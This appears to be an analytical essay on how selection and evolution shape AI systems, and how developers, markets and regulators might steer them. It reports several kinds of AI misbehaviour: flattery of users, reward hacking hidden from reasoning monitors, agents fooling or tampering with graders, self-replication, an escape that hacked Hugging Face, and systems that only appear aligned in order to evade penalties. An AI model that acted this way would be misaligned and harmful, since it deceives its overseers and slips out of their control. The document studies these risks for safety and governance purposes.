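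This conclusion depends on what the environment rewards. An agent that breaks the law has an advantage only if the profits exceed the fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Hendrycks also points out that a product can spread because it is useful or because it only appears useful, and this holds even if breaking the law is unprofitable. Buyers choose by what they can observe, so they will not select against work that only looks good if they can't tell it from good work.

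### The domestication argument

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Wild wolves and bred poodles both meet the three minimal requirements, but the expectation of selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by not breeding from aggressive ones, and Boudry and Friederich think developers, customers and regulators mostly select AI systems in the same way. They add that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since an army could breed AI systems to kill.

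Boudry and Friederich also cite aviation, where competition made the product safer because passengers wanted safe flights and regulators enforced standards. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. But a plane crash is public and hurts the airline, while a buyer may never notice an AI system's mistakes, or the mistakes may harm other people instead. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has far more uses than a reactor or an aircraft, and that its designers understand it less well.

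They also consider whether an AI system that understands how people choose between systems could behave well until it is chosen. They answer that it would need a selfish motive to do this, so the objection assumes what it sets out to prove. That answer covers only deliberate deception. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 variants, of which 900 behave well, 90 misbehave during the tests, and 10 misbehave only in situations the tests don't cover. Discarding the 90 reduces the share that misbehave from 10% to about 1%, but the same tests cannot find the other 10, even if they have no motive to hide. Those 10 would become more common if whatever causes their misbehaviour also made them more useful to buyers.

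### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, distinguishes two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control which systems reproduce. In the ecosystem scenario, systems spread according to what succeeds in an open environment, and nobody controls their reproduction.

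Müller and colleagues' evidence for the dangers of the ecosystem scenario includes Tierra, an experiment in which small programs copied themselves and competed for a computer's memory and processing time. Parasitic programs evolved, followed by parasites of those parasites. This required no intelligence, so Müller and colleagues expect evolving AI to become dangerous well before it matches human abilities.

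They also doubt that the breeder scenario is stable. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers bred animals for traits that did not make them harder to control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may make it harder to control. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. That is weak evidence about agents that can run code and send messages, because a chess program can only choose moves.

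The paper recommends that people keep "absolute and complete" central control over AI reproduction. This would be direct intervention, since an authority would decide which systems anyone may copy. It also proposes reshaping selection so that deceptive systems do worse, which is indirect steering.

Central control would be hard because so many people already copy and modify published models. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compares the situation to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops and dogs without a central plan, and argues that varied preferences make it less likely that all AI will evolve in one direction. On the website Picbreeder, users bred images by choosing the ones they liked. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) studies the site and argues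 that selection in many changing directions favours genetic structures that allow large, coordinated changes. Many breeders may therefore produce AI systems that are varied but also quick to change.

Fisheries suggest a more serious problem with the domestication argument. Nobody in a fishery wants fish that mature small and early, but people's choices can still favour such fish. Similarly, if thousands of firms each choose the agent that finishes the most tasks, they could together favour agents that ignore restrictions. Boudry and Friederich discuss what Darwin called unconscious selection, but still expect foresight to prevent selfish traits. Controlling which systems people copy is not enough to prevent unwanted traits from spreading if nobody measures those traits.

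### The exchange in PNAS

In a PNAS commentary, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but said the original paper overstated how close it is. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), which the journal published on 2 July, argued that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answered that dog breeders knew nothing about genes either. But a developer's mistake can affect millions of copies of a system, whereas a breeder's usually affects one litter.

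The reply also cites two studies in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case without explicit prompting and in the other by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Müller and colleagues concede that this ability did not evolve, but say it makes the ecosystem scenario possible. A reader responding to Boudry cited an incident in which a system running OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The incident weakens Boudry's claim that AI has always been under "total domestication", but it is not an example of selection, which would require some variants to leave more copies than others and pass on the traits responsible.

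The paper also invokes the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that precaution can itself cause harm, as when fear of nuclear power prolonged the burning of fossil fuels. This is a good objection to restricting AI in general, but a weak one to restricting self-replicating agents, because doing so would sacrifice few obvious benefits. Boudry himself supports banning the release of such agents.

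### Antibiotics, feral dogs and computer viruses

Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for ways to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this for AI that has gone feral. The comparison gives the right direction of selection but not its speed. For example, Arizona's pink bollworms stayed susceptible to Bt cotton for a decade. The comparison also applies only if some copies survive. A company can delete every copy of a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't delete the copies of a published model that other people hold.

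A reader of Boudry's essay noted that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because their ancestors were pets. An escaped AI system would similarly start with the habits its developers gave it, which is somewhat reassuring. But it would keep those habits only as long as they did not reduce its spread, and a person with the weights could remove them much faster than anyone could breed tameness out of dogs.

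Boudry calls computer viruses the closest analogue to feral AI and notes that decades of attack and defence have not led to catastrophe. However, Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution because they reproduce without variation. The absence of catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that defences would hold against replicators that do evolve.

Boudry also argues that predators rarely eliminate their prey and that viruses often become less lethal. These are reasonable generalisations about species with a long shared history, but introduced species are a better comparison for a new kind of AI. The rosy wolfsnail, introduced to Moorea, wiped out the island's native tree snails in the wild, and the second virus used against rabbits in Australia became more virulent.

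### How AI differs from organisms

Exact copying mostly makes AI easier to steer. Test results from one copy apply to others with the same instructions and memory, and copying errors supply little variation for selection to act on. But identical copies share every flaw, so a failure that would affect only a few animals in a varied population could affect every copy.

AI systems can also pass on what they acquire. Baits taught some crocodiles to avoid cane toads, but the crocodiles' young had to learn this for themselves. A developer who corrects a model can build every later version on the corrected one. Bad habits can also be passed on, as when an agent records one in a memory file that later agents read.

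People can design changes to AI systems instead of waiting for useful mutations. This makes steering easier as long as people do the designing, but AI systems may increasingly do it themselves. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares an AI system that finds and incorporates useful code with bacteria that acquire resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. Boudry and Friederich think such borrowing weakens natural selection because it mixes lines of descent. But bacteria swap genes often and still evolve resistance quickly, so mixed descent may make selection harder to trace without weakening it.

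Short generations speed up both learning and mistakes. Officials get one mallard count a year, while a developer can compare thousands of test runs in a day. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, modelled what happens when the tests measure the wrong thing. Individuals in their model choose between two actions, and only those whose action matches the environment reproduce. If the first action succeeds with probability p and a share f of individuals choose it, the long-run growth a population loses is

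p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

The loss is zero when f equals p. If p is 0.8 and f starts at 0.5, the loss is 0.19, and the population's growth factor per generation is typically about 82% of the best possible. If agents then improve themselves using an evaluator that wrongly sets p to 0.3, f moves towards 0.3. Their scores keep rising, but the loss grows to 0.53 and the growth factor falls to 59% of the best possible.

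Lo and Zhao find that agents that generate and test more variants reach the wrong target sooner. Natural selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, but perhaps slowly. The model is too simple to predict how fast any real AI system will change, but it does show that faster improvement does not protect against a wrong evaluation.

The last difference is that AI systems, unlike bollworms or cod, may model the people who select them. An AI system might recognise a test and behave differently during it, which makes steering by test results less reliable. The same understanding also lets people explain to an AI system what they want.

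### Personas that spread through users

The best-known case of an AI trait spreading without a developer intending it began in 2025. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes "spiral personas", chatbot characters that claimed to be conscious, often used spiral imagery and formed close relationships with users. Users posted "seeds", short prompts designed to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez traced almost all the personas to ChatGPT, probably GPT-4o. Users often moved them to other companies' models, in many cases at the chatbot's suggestion. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that in about 30% of cases the persona went on to organise a project, such as spreading seeds.

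*Persona Parasitology* argues that the thing being copied is a pattern of text and ideas, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A friendly persona could therefore be a symptom of a pattern that harms people. The essay predicts that patterns relying on a long relationship with a user will do less harm, because they depend on the user continuing to function. Patterns that spread through posts into the training data of future models don't depend on the user in this way.

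The spread is better documented than the selection. People who post about their chatbots are easier to find than people who don't, so the 30% figure may be too high for users in general. Many users may also have copied the prompts because they believed they were helping a conscious being, which would make human beliefs a large part of why the text spread. *Persona Parasitology* proposed that if the personas still look alike in late 2026, with the same style and audience, that would be evidence against strong selection. Testing this would take a new survey of the personas.

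The similarity between personas may also come from the models themselves rather than from copying. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, used a language model to rewrite prompts over successive generations, keeping those that spread best between AI agents. Talk of consciousness, resonance and echoes kept appearing, largely regardless of the idea each prompt promoted. Two personas that use this language may therefore have no common ancestor. But the model that rewrote the prompts could have learned the language from posts like those Lopez collected.

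In one of their experiments, six agents shared a coding project. The researchers gave one agent an ideology to spread and allowed it only to send messages. They counted another agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the ideology. A belief in the importance of whales spread among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, and they started a project to preserve whale sounds. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Spread was much weaker when the first agent could reach the group only through one other agent.

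A short warning in an agent's instructions almost completely protected it. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk real but currently limited, and caution that larger networks of agents could allow more virulent strains to evolve. Because the researchers designed the ideologies and bred the prompts, the experiment shows that ideas can spread between agents but doesn't measure how often this happens spontaneously.

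### Recognising a system that can evolve

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need a way to tell when a breeder scenario is becoming an ecosystem. They would check an AI deployment for five properties:

- it can create new copies or instances by itself
- its prompts, memories, code or other features persist in later versions
- something produces variation, such as fine-tuning or self-modification
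- rewards, user engagement, market success or evasion of controls favour some variants over others
- it can act on the outside world, for example through a browser or cloud computing account

By this list, the spiral personas persisted, varied and were probably selected through engagement, but they depended on people to copy them. The system that hacked Hugging Face could act on the outside world, but that alone does not show that it had descendants with inherited differences.

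Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to record what each prompt, memory, adapter (a small add-on set of weights) and merged model was derived from. Developers would also have to stop agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own and be able to revoke any variant. These rules could work for companies that regulators can inspect, but they would do little about someone who runs a modified copy of a published model at home and keeps no records.

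## Attempts to shape which AI systems succeed

Rules such as Rana and Singh's restrict what developers' agents may do. Developers, users and governments also influence AI systems less directly, by deciding which behaviour training rewards, which version a company releases and which products make money. The results observed so far come mostly from AI companies, and in several cases this selection favoured something nobody wanted.

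### Flattery that users rewarded

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts, and encourage anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why. In the last stage of training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

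Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer wins 7.4 to 6.6. At 30% it still wins, 7.1 to 6.9, but at 40% it loses, 6.8 to 7.2. Starting from 20%, two changes that each add ten percentage points would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would produce a model that flatters.

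This was a training effect. Selection among systems came afterwards, when OpenAI chose between the new version and the old one. The new version did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead because of the users' response. User approval had helped shape the model in training, so it was a poor independent check.

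OpenAI completed the release of its GPT‑4o update on 25 April, began withdrawing it on 28 April and needed about a day to restore the old version. It could withdraw the update because the model ran on servers it controlled. It then promised to test for flattery and to let behavioural problems block a release even when users like the product. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, which should help, although a person can be satisfied for years with a chatbot that always agrees.

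### Private contests for a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a public website, showed users answers from two unnamed models and ranked models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that a few companies could privately test many model variants there and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released its Llama 4 models. This is selection among systems, because the variants compete and the best scorer goes forward.

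The winner may be no better than the rest. Suppose a company enters 27 identical models with a true score of 1,200, and each measured score is typically off by 10 points. The highest of the 27 measured scores will be about 1,220 on average. In the breeder's equation, the selection differential is 20 points and the heritability is zero, so the winner's score returns to 1,200 when the public votes on it. If the variants differ, for example in the friendliness or length of their answers, the contest favours whatever voters like at a glance, and the company passes that trait on by releasing the winner.

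The study recommended limiting the number of private variants and stopping companies from withdrawing scores. Both measures would change what the contest rewards without setting rules for how any company's model should behave.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking (earning a high score through a shortcut). For example, a coding model might rig a program to pass its tests without doing the task. In a small training run at Google, a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

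According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, unmentioned hacks would have increased from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that searched for hacking-related words would have recorded a large improvement.

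In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence about hacking. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The run was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

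Training alone produced this result, but selection could spread it. A developer choosing between this model and a more candid one by reading their reasoning would probably choose this one.

A developer can correct a flaw caused by training by changing the reward, but a flaw that spreads because customers prefer it will return unless their choices change too. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could replace some of the guesswork about where a bad trait came from.

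### Shelving a finished model

In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

This decision was a cull, as in breeding, because it removed the whole system whether or not anyone knew what had caused the fault. Its lasting effect depends on what the developer builds next. A new model that starts from the same weights may inherit the fault, and retraining until a model passes may only make the fault harder to find.

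Suppose half of all candidate models have a serious fault and the tests catch 80% of the faulty ones. Then 40% of candidates fail, and one in six of those that pass is faulty. Now suppose retraining hides the faults without removing any, so the tests catch only 40% of the faulty models. Only 20% of candidates fail, which looks like progress, but three in eight of those that pass are faulty. New tests that the developer did not use during retraining would help show whether retraining had removed the faults or hidden them.

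A developer that carries out a cull also loses sales while its rivals keep selling, so a company with strict standards could lose market share to a laxer one. Most proposals for outside pressure try to remove that disadvantage.

### Liability, insurance and procurement

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for more of the risk they create. Ordinary liability does this badly for very large harms because a company can lose only what it has. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the company's expected loss is only $50 million, so it has no financial reason to spend $100 million a year on preventing the disaster.

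Weil proposes adding punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals the same danger. If such accidents happen once every ten years, an extra $4.5 billion for each would make up the missing $450 million a year. Weil would also require insurance, so that an insurer with money at stake examines the system and charges more for a riskier one.

Liability puts pressure on companies and should favour AI systems that rarely cause harm, but in practice it favours systems to which courts can rarely trace harm. Companies are most likely to evade liability by keeping few records, so that victims cannot prove what went wrong. They could also put their riskiest products in a subsidiary with few assets, though compulsory insurance would make that less useful. Insurers struggle to set prices because they have no long history of AI disasters to draw on.

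Governments can also influence which AI systems succeed through what they buy. A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The threat of losing federal contracts is meant to select for models that give accurate, neutral answers. A supplier could evade this pressure by training a separate version for the government or by preparing its model for the questions officials are likely to ask. People also disagree about what counts as neutral, so the order could instead favor models that agree with whoever writes the test.

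Unlike liability, procurement lets a buyer act before anything goes wrong. But a supplier that earns little from the government can ignore its purchasing requirements.

### Markets designed for AI agents

Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, proposes building good incentives into the markets where AI agents trade. The proposal, published by the university as *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves*, draws on mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works backwards to the rules that produce it. One aim of mechanism design is incentive compatibility, which means that participants do best by telling the truth.

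In a sealed auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, an agent gains nothing by misstating what the item is worth to it. Suppose one agent values an hour of computing time at $10 and another values it at $7. If both bid honestly, the first wins and pays $7, a gain of $3. It would still have paid $7 if it had bid $8, and it would have lost the auction and the $3 gain if it had bid less than $7. If profit determines which agents survive, these rules should favour honest ones.

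The guarantee can fail when the same agents meet repeatedly. If the second agent bids $1 today and the first returns the favour tomorrow, both pay far less and the seller loses. Marwala notes that researchers have documented pricing algorithms that learned to hold prices steady without an agreement between the firms. Nobody has to program the collusion, so a ban on price-fixing agreements may not cover it. Trading algorithms trained on similar data can also react identically in a crisis, which removes the variety of strategies that normally steadies a market.

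Marwala therefore wants continuous audits, a compulsory stress test before any large automated market opens, and a named regulator with the power to shut the market down. Although Marwala favors steering by incentives, this shutdown power is direct intervention.

### Ostrom's rules for the commons

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations. The successful ones tended to have clear membership, monitoring by the users themselves, and penalties that started mild and increased with each offence. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) proposes adapting such rules to organisations that employ both people and AI agents.

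Harré uses a version of the Price equation that separates selection between groups from selection within them. Suppose Firm A has eight cooperative agents and two selfish ones, and Firm B has two cooperative and eight selfish. Managers in each firm copy the selfish agents more often because those agents take credit for others' work. But Firm A does better and expands, ending with 12 cooperative and 4 selfish agents, while Firm B ends with 1 and 8. The cooperative share falls within both firms, from 80% to 75% in Firm A and from 20% to 11% in Firm B, but rises from 50% to 52% across the two combined.

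Penalties inside the firms could strengthen that result. If they removed the selfish agents' advantage, Firm A would end with 12 cooperative and 3 selfish agents and Firm B with 1 and 4, so 65% of all agents would be cooperative.

Penalties that grow with repeated offences, through the loss of access or resources, are meant to select for cooperation. Operators would most likely evade them by giving an AI agent a new identity. A fisher who breaks the rules still lives in the same village next year, but an operator can delete an agent with a bad record and start a fresh copy in seconds. Growing penalties therefore require identities that operators cannot easily replace. Cooperation within a group can also harm outsiders, as it does in price-fixing.

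### When help from people favours aligned systems

All these proposals depend on someone telling good systems from bad ones. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models what happens when people sometimes get this wrong. In the model, selection acts on lineages, which are families of AI instances that share weights and infrastructure. An aligned instance uses a share, c, of its resources to provide a service to people and the rest to make copies. A self-directed instance uses all its resources to make copies. Lineages differ in f, the share of their instances that act in the aligned way, and descendants inherit f. The model does not require any AI system to care about people or plan ahead.

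In each cycle of training and deployment there is a probability p of a shock, such as a flaw in the shared weights, that hits every instance at once. People restore aligned instances with probability s and self-directed ones with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their help. A lineage may also be able to restore itself. If people offer no other rewards, selection favours

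f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)H/(2s − 1)

where H is the lineage's own capacity for restoration divided by that of people, and f* cannot go below 0 or above 1. The first term is the value of good behaviour as insurance against shocks. The second subtracts the help that self-directed instances receive by mistake, and the third subtracts what the lineage can do for itself.

Suppose shocks occur in 2% of cycles and helping people uses 10% of an instance's resources. If people always judge correctly and the lineage cannot restore itself, selection favours an aligned share of 20%. If people judge correctly 95% of the time, the share falls to about 15%. If the lineage can also restore itself a tenth as well as people can, the share falls to about 4%. Without self-restoration, the share reaches zero once people's accuracy drops to about 86%.

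Dependence on people is therefore not enough to make AI systems helpful. If people restored every lineage equally, the helpful ones would be at a disadvantage to their rivals and gain nothing in return for helping. Lo and Zhao also find that growth in the AI population can be enough to weaken the incentive to help, because limited human help is spread over more instances.

### When penalties favour pretence

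In a separate part of the model, which has no shocks or rewards, people still control which systems developers may copy. An instance that people judge to be self-directed loses a share π of its offspring, and people misjudge a share ε of ordinary instances, both aligned and self-directed. Lo and Zhao add two types that can avoid this penalty, each of which gives up some fitness to do so. The "display" type looks aligned while remaining self-directed, and the "escape" type copies itself outside the channels that people control.

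The table shows each type's growth when compliance reduces growth by 10%, display by 15% and escape by 20%, and people misjudge 10% of ordinary instances. A self-directed system with no penalty has a growth value of 1.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | compliant |
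| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | display |

A weak penalty costs less than behaving well, so self-directed systems win. A very strong penalty hurts compliant systems that people misjudge, while display systems escape it entirely. Genuine compliance wins only if

c/(1 − 2ε + cε) < π < (k − c)/(ε(1 − c))

where k is the cost of display or escape, whichever is cheaper. With the numbers in the table, the penalty has to lie between about 12% and 56%.

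Improving people's judgement widens this range faster than adjusting the penalty. If people misjudged only 5% of ordinary instances, the upper limit would exceed 100%, so no penalty would be too strong. But penalties of any strength would fail if looking aligned were easier than being aligned.

The upper limit also depends on assuming that people never catch a display system. If they caught display systems at least as often as they wrongly penalised compliant ones, a harsher penalty would no longer give display systems an advantage. The model therefore strongly supports using tests that are hard to fake, and only weakly supports mild penalties.

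Some evidence suggests that both ways around the penalty are realistic. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which much of the activity of roughly 1,200 agents was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of the agents took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face. These agents had not been through generations of selection for evasion, so selection would have had evasive behavior to act on from the start.

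Good behaviour established by penalties can also fade once the penalties end. Suppose people then help all systems equally, and full alignment puts a system at a 5% disadvantage each cycle. After 50 cycles, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems would fall to about 8% of its starting value. Lo and Zhao treat 50 cycles as one human generation, so a check a year or two after the penalties ended could be falsely reassuring.

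The model is less convincing about people. It assumes that humans inherit their willingness to check AI systems, and that checking declines because, as with planting a refuge, one person bears the burden and everyone benefits. Human populations evolve far too slowly for this to matter soon, and governments can pay inspectors. But the same incentive applies to companies and countries, which can change within a few years.

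Chance also matters. In 52% of 1,000 simulations that differed only in the timing of shocks, alignment rose far enough within ten human generations to keep the human population growing. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody has good estimates of the inputs.

### The case for rules and licences

Licensing can stop a dangerous system before anyone uses it, whereas liability and market pressure mostly work after a failure. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) proposed safety standards for the most capable models and discussed licensing as a way to enforce them. The case for licensing is strongest for irreparable harms, such as an agent that spreads beyond anyone's control, because bankrupting the company responsible would come too late to prevent them.

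Licensing the largest AI developers is also more practical than ecological experience might suggest. India could not inspect seven million cotton farms, but only a few companies train the most capable models. Licensing, like central control over copying, becomes less practical once a company publishes a model's weights.

Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, argues that direct rules tend to fail because people adapt to them. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act sort systems into risk categories and set duties for each. Firms can then split a product into parts that fall below a threshold, or produce documents that satisfy an auditor without changing the product. Paz's main evidence comes from efforts to reduce dropout among engineering students, who adjusted to the university's categories instead of learning more. Paz recommends simulating how people will respond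 to a rule before adopting it.

This is a good reason to test rules, but not to prefer incentives, which also provoke adaptation. Display systems in Lo and Zhao's model are an adaptation to a penalty, and the companies on the leaderboard adapted to a ranking. With a direct rule, an inspector can sometimes check for the forbidden act itself, for example by testing whether an agent can rent computers without approval. Incentives suit traits that nobody can define well enough to forbid, such as flattery.

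A government could combine licences for dangerous capabilities with liability for the harm that remains. How companies and regulators would adapt to this combination is still an open question. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) list it among six research priorities in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, and suggest that small changes in regulation could have large effects that depend on their timing.

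### Whether the institutions will keep favouring people

Courts, customers and governments can steer AI towards what people want only if they continue to respond to people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that they could stop responding without any AI system seizing power. People influence the economy and the state deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also because both depend on their work and spending. Consumer spending is about 70% of US economic output, and roughly 60% of output goes to workers, so a business or government that ignored people entirely would soon run short of money and labour.

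If AI systems did most of the work, people would earn a smaller share of income and have less to spend. Competition would push companies to remove human checks, as Hendrycks also argues. A state that relied on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. These changes could reinforce each other. For example, companies could use their new wealth to lobby for rules that favour further automation.

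In indirect steering, the selection pressure could therefore change even as selection continues. Suppose a hospital buys the diagnostic system that its patients and doctors trust most. Later, an AI agent takes over the buying and chooses by cost per case, and then another AI agent starts writing the tests. The hospital still selects among systems, but patients have less and less influence over what it selects for. A regulator that tested only the diagnostic systems would miss this change, because each system could meet its specification.

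Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each AI system with its designer's intentions would not stop people from losing influence, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this loss. Their conclusion depends on how much of people's influence comes from being useful. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote, so legal rights can protect a group whose labour nobody needs. But retired people live in states that still depend on other people's work, and no country has tested whether those rights would last without it. Influence also depends on ownership, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could remain wealthy through shares or redistribution while losing their relative influence over the economy.

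In Lo and Zhao's model, AI systems that depend completely on people still gain nothing from helping them unless people direct their support to the helpful systems. This complicates the argument for keeping people necessary, which would protect them only if someone also kept checking which systems deserved support. Lo and Zhao recommend building institutions for this now, while people still decide which systems developers copy.
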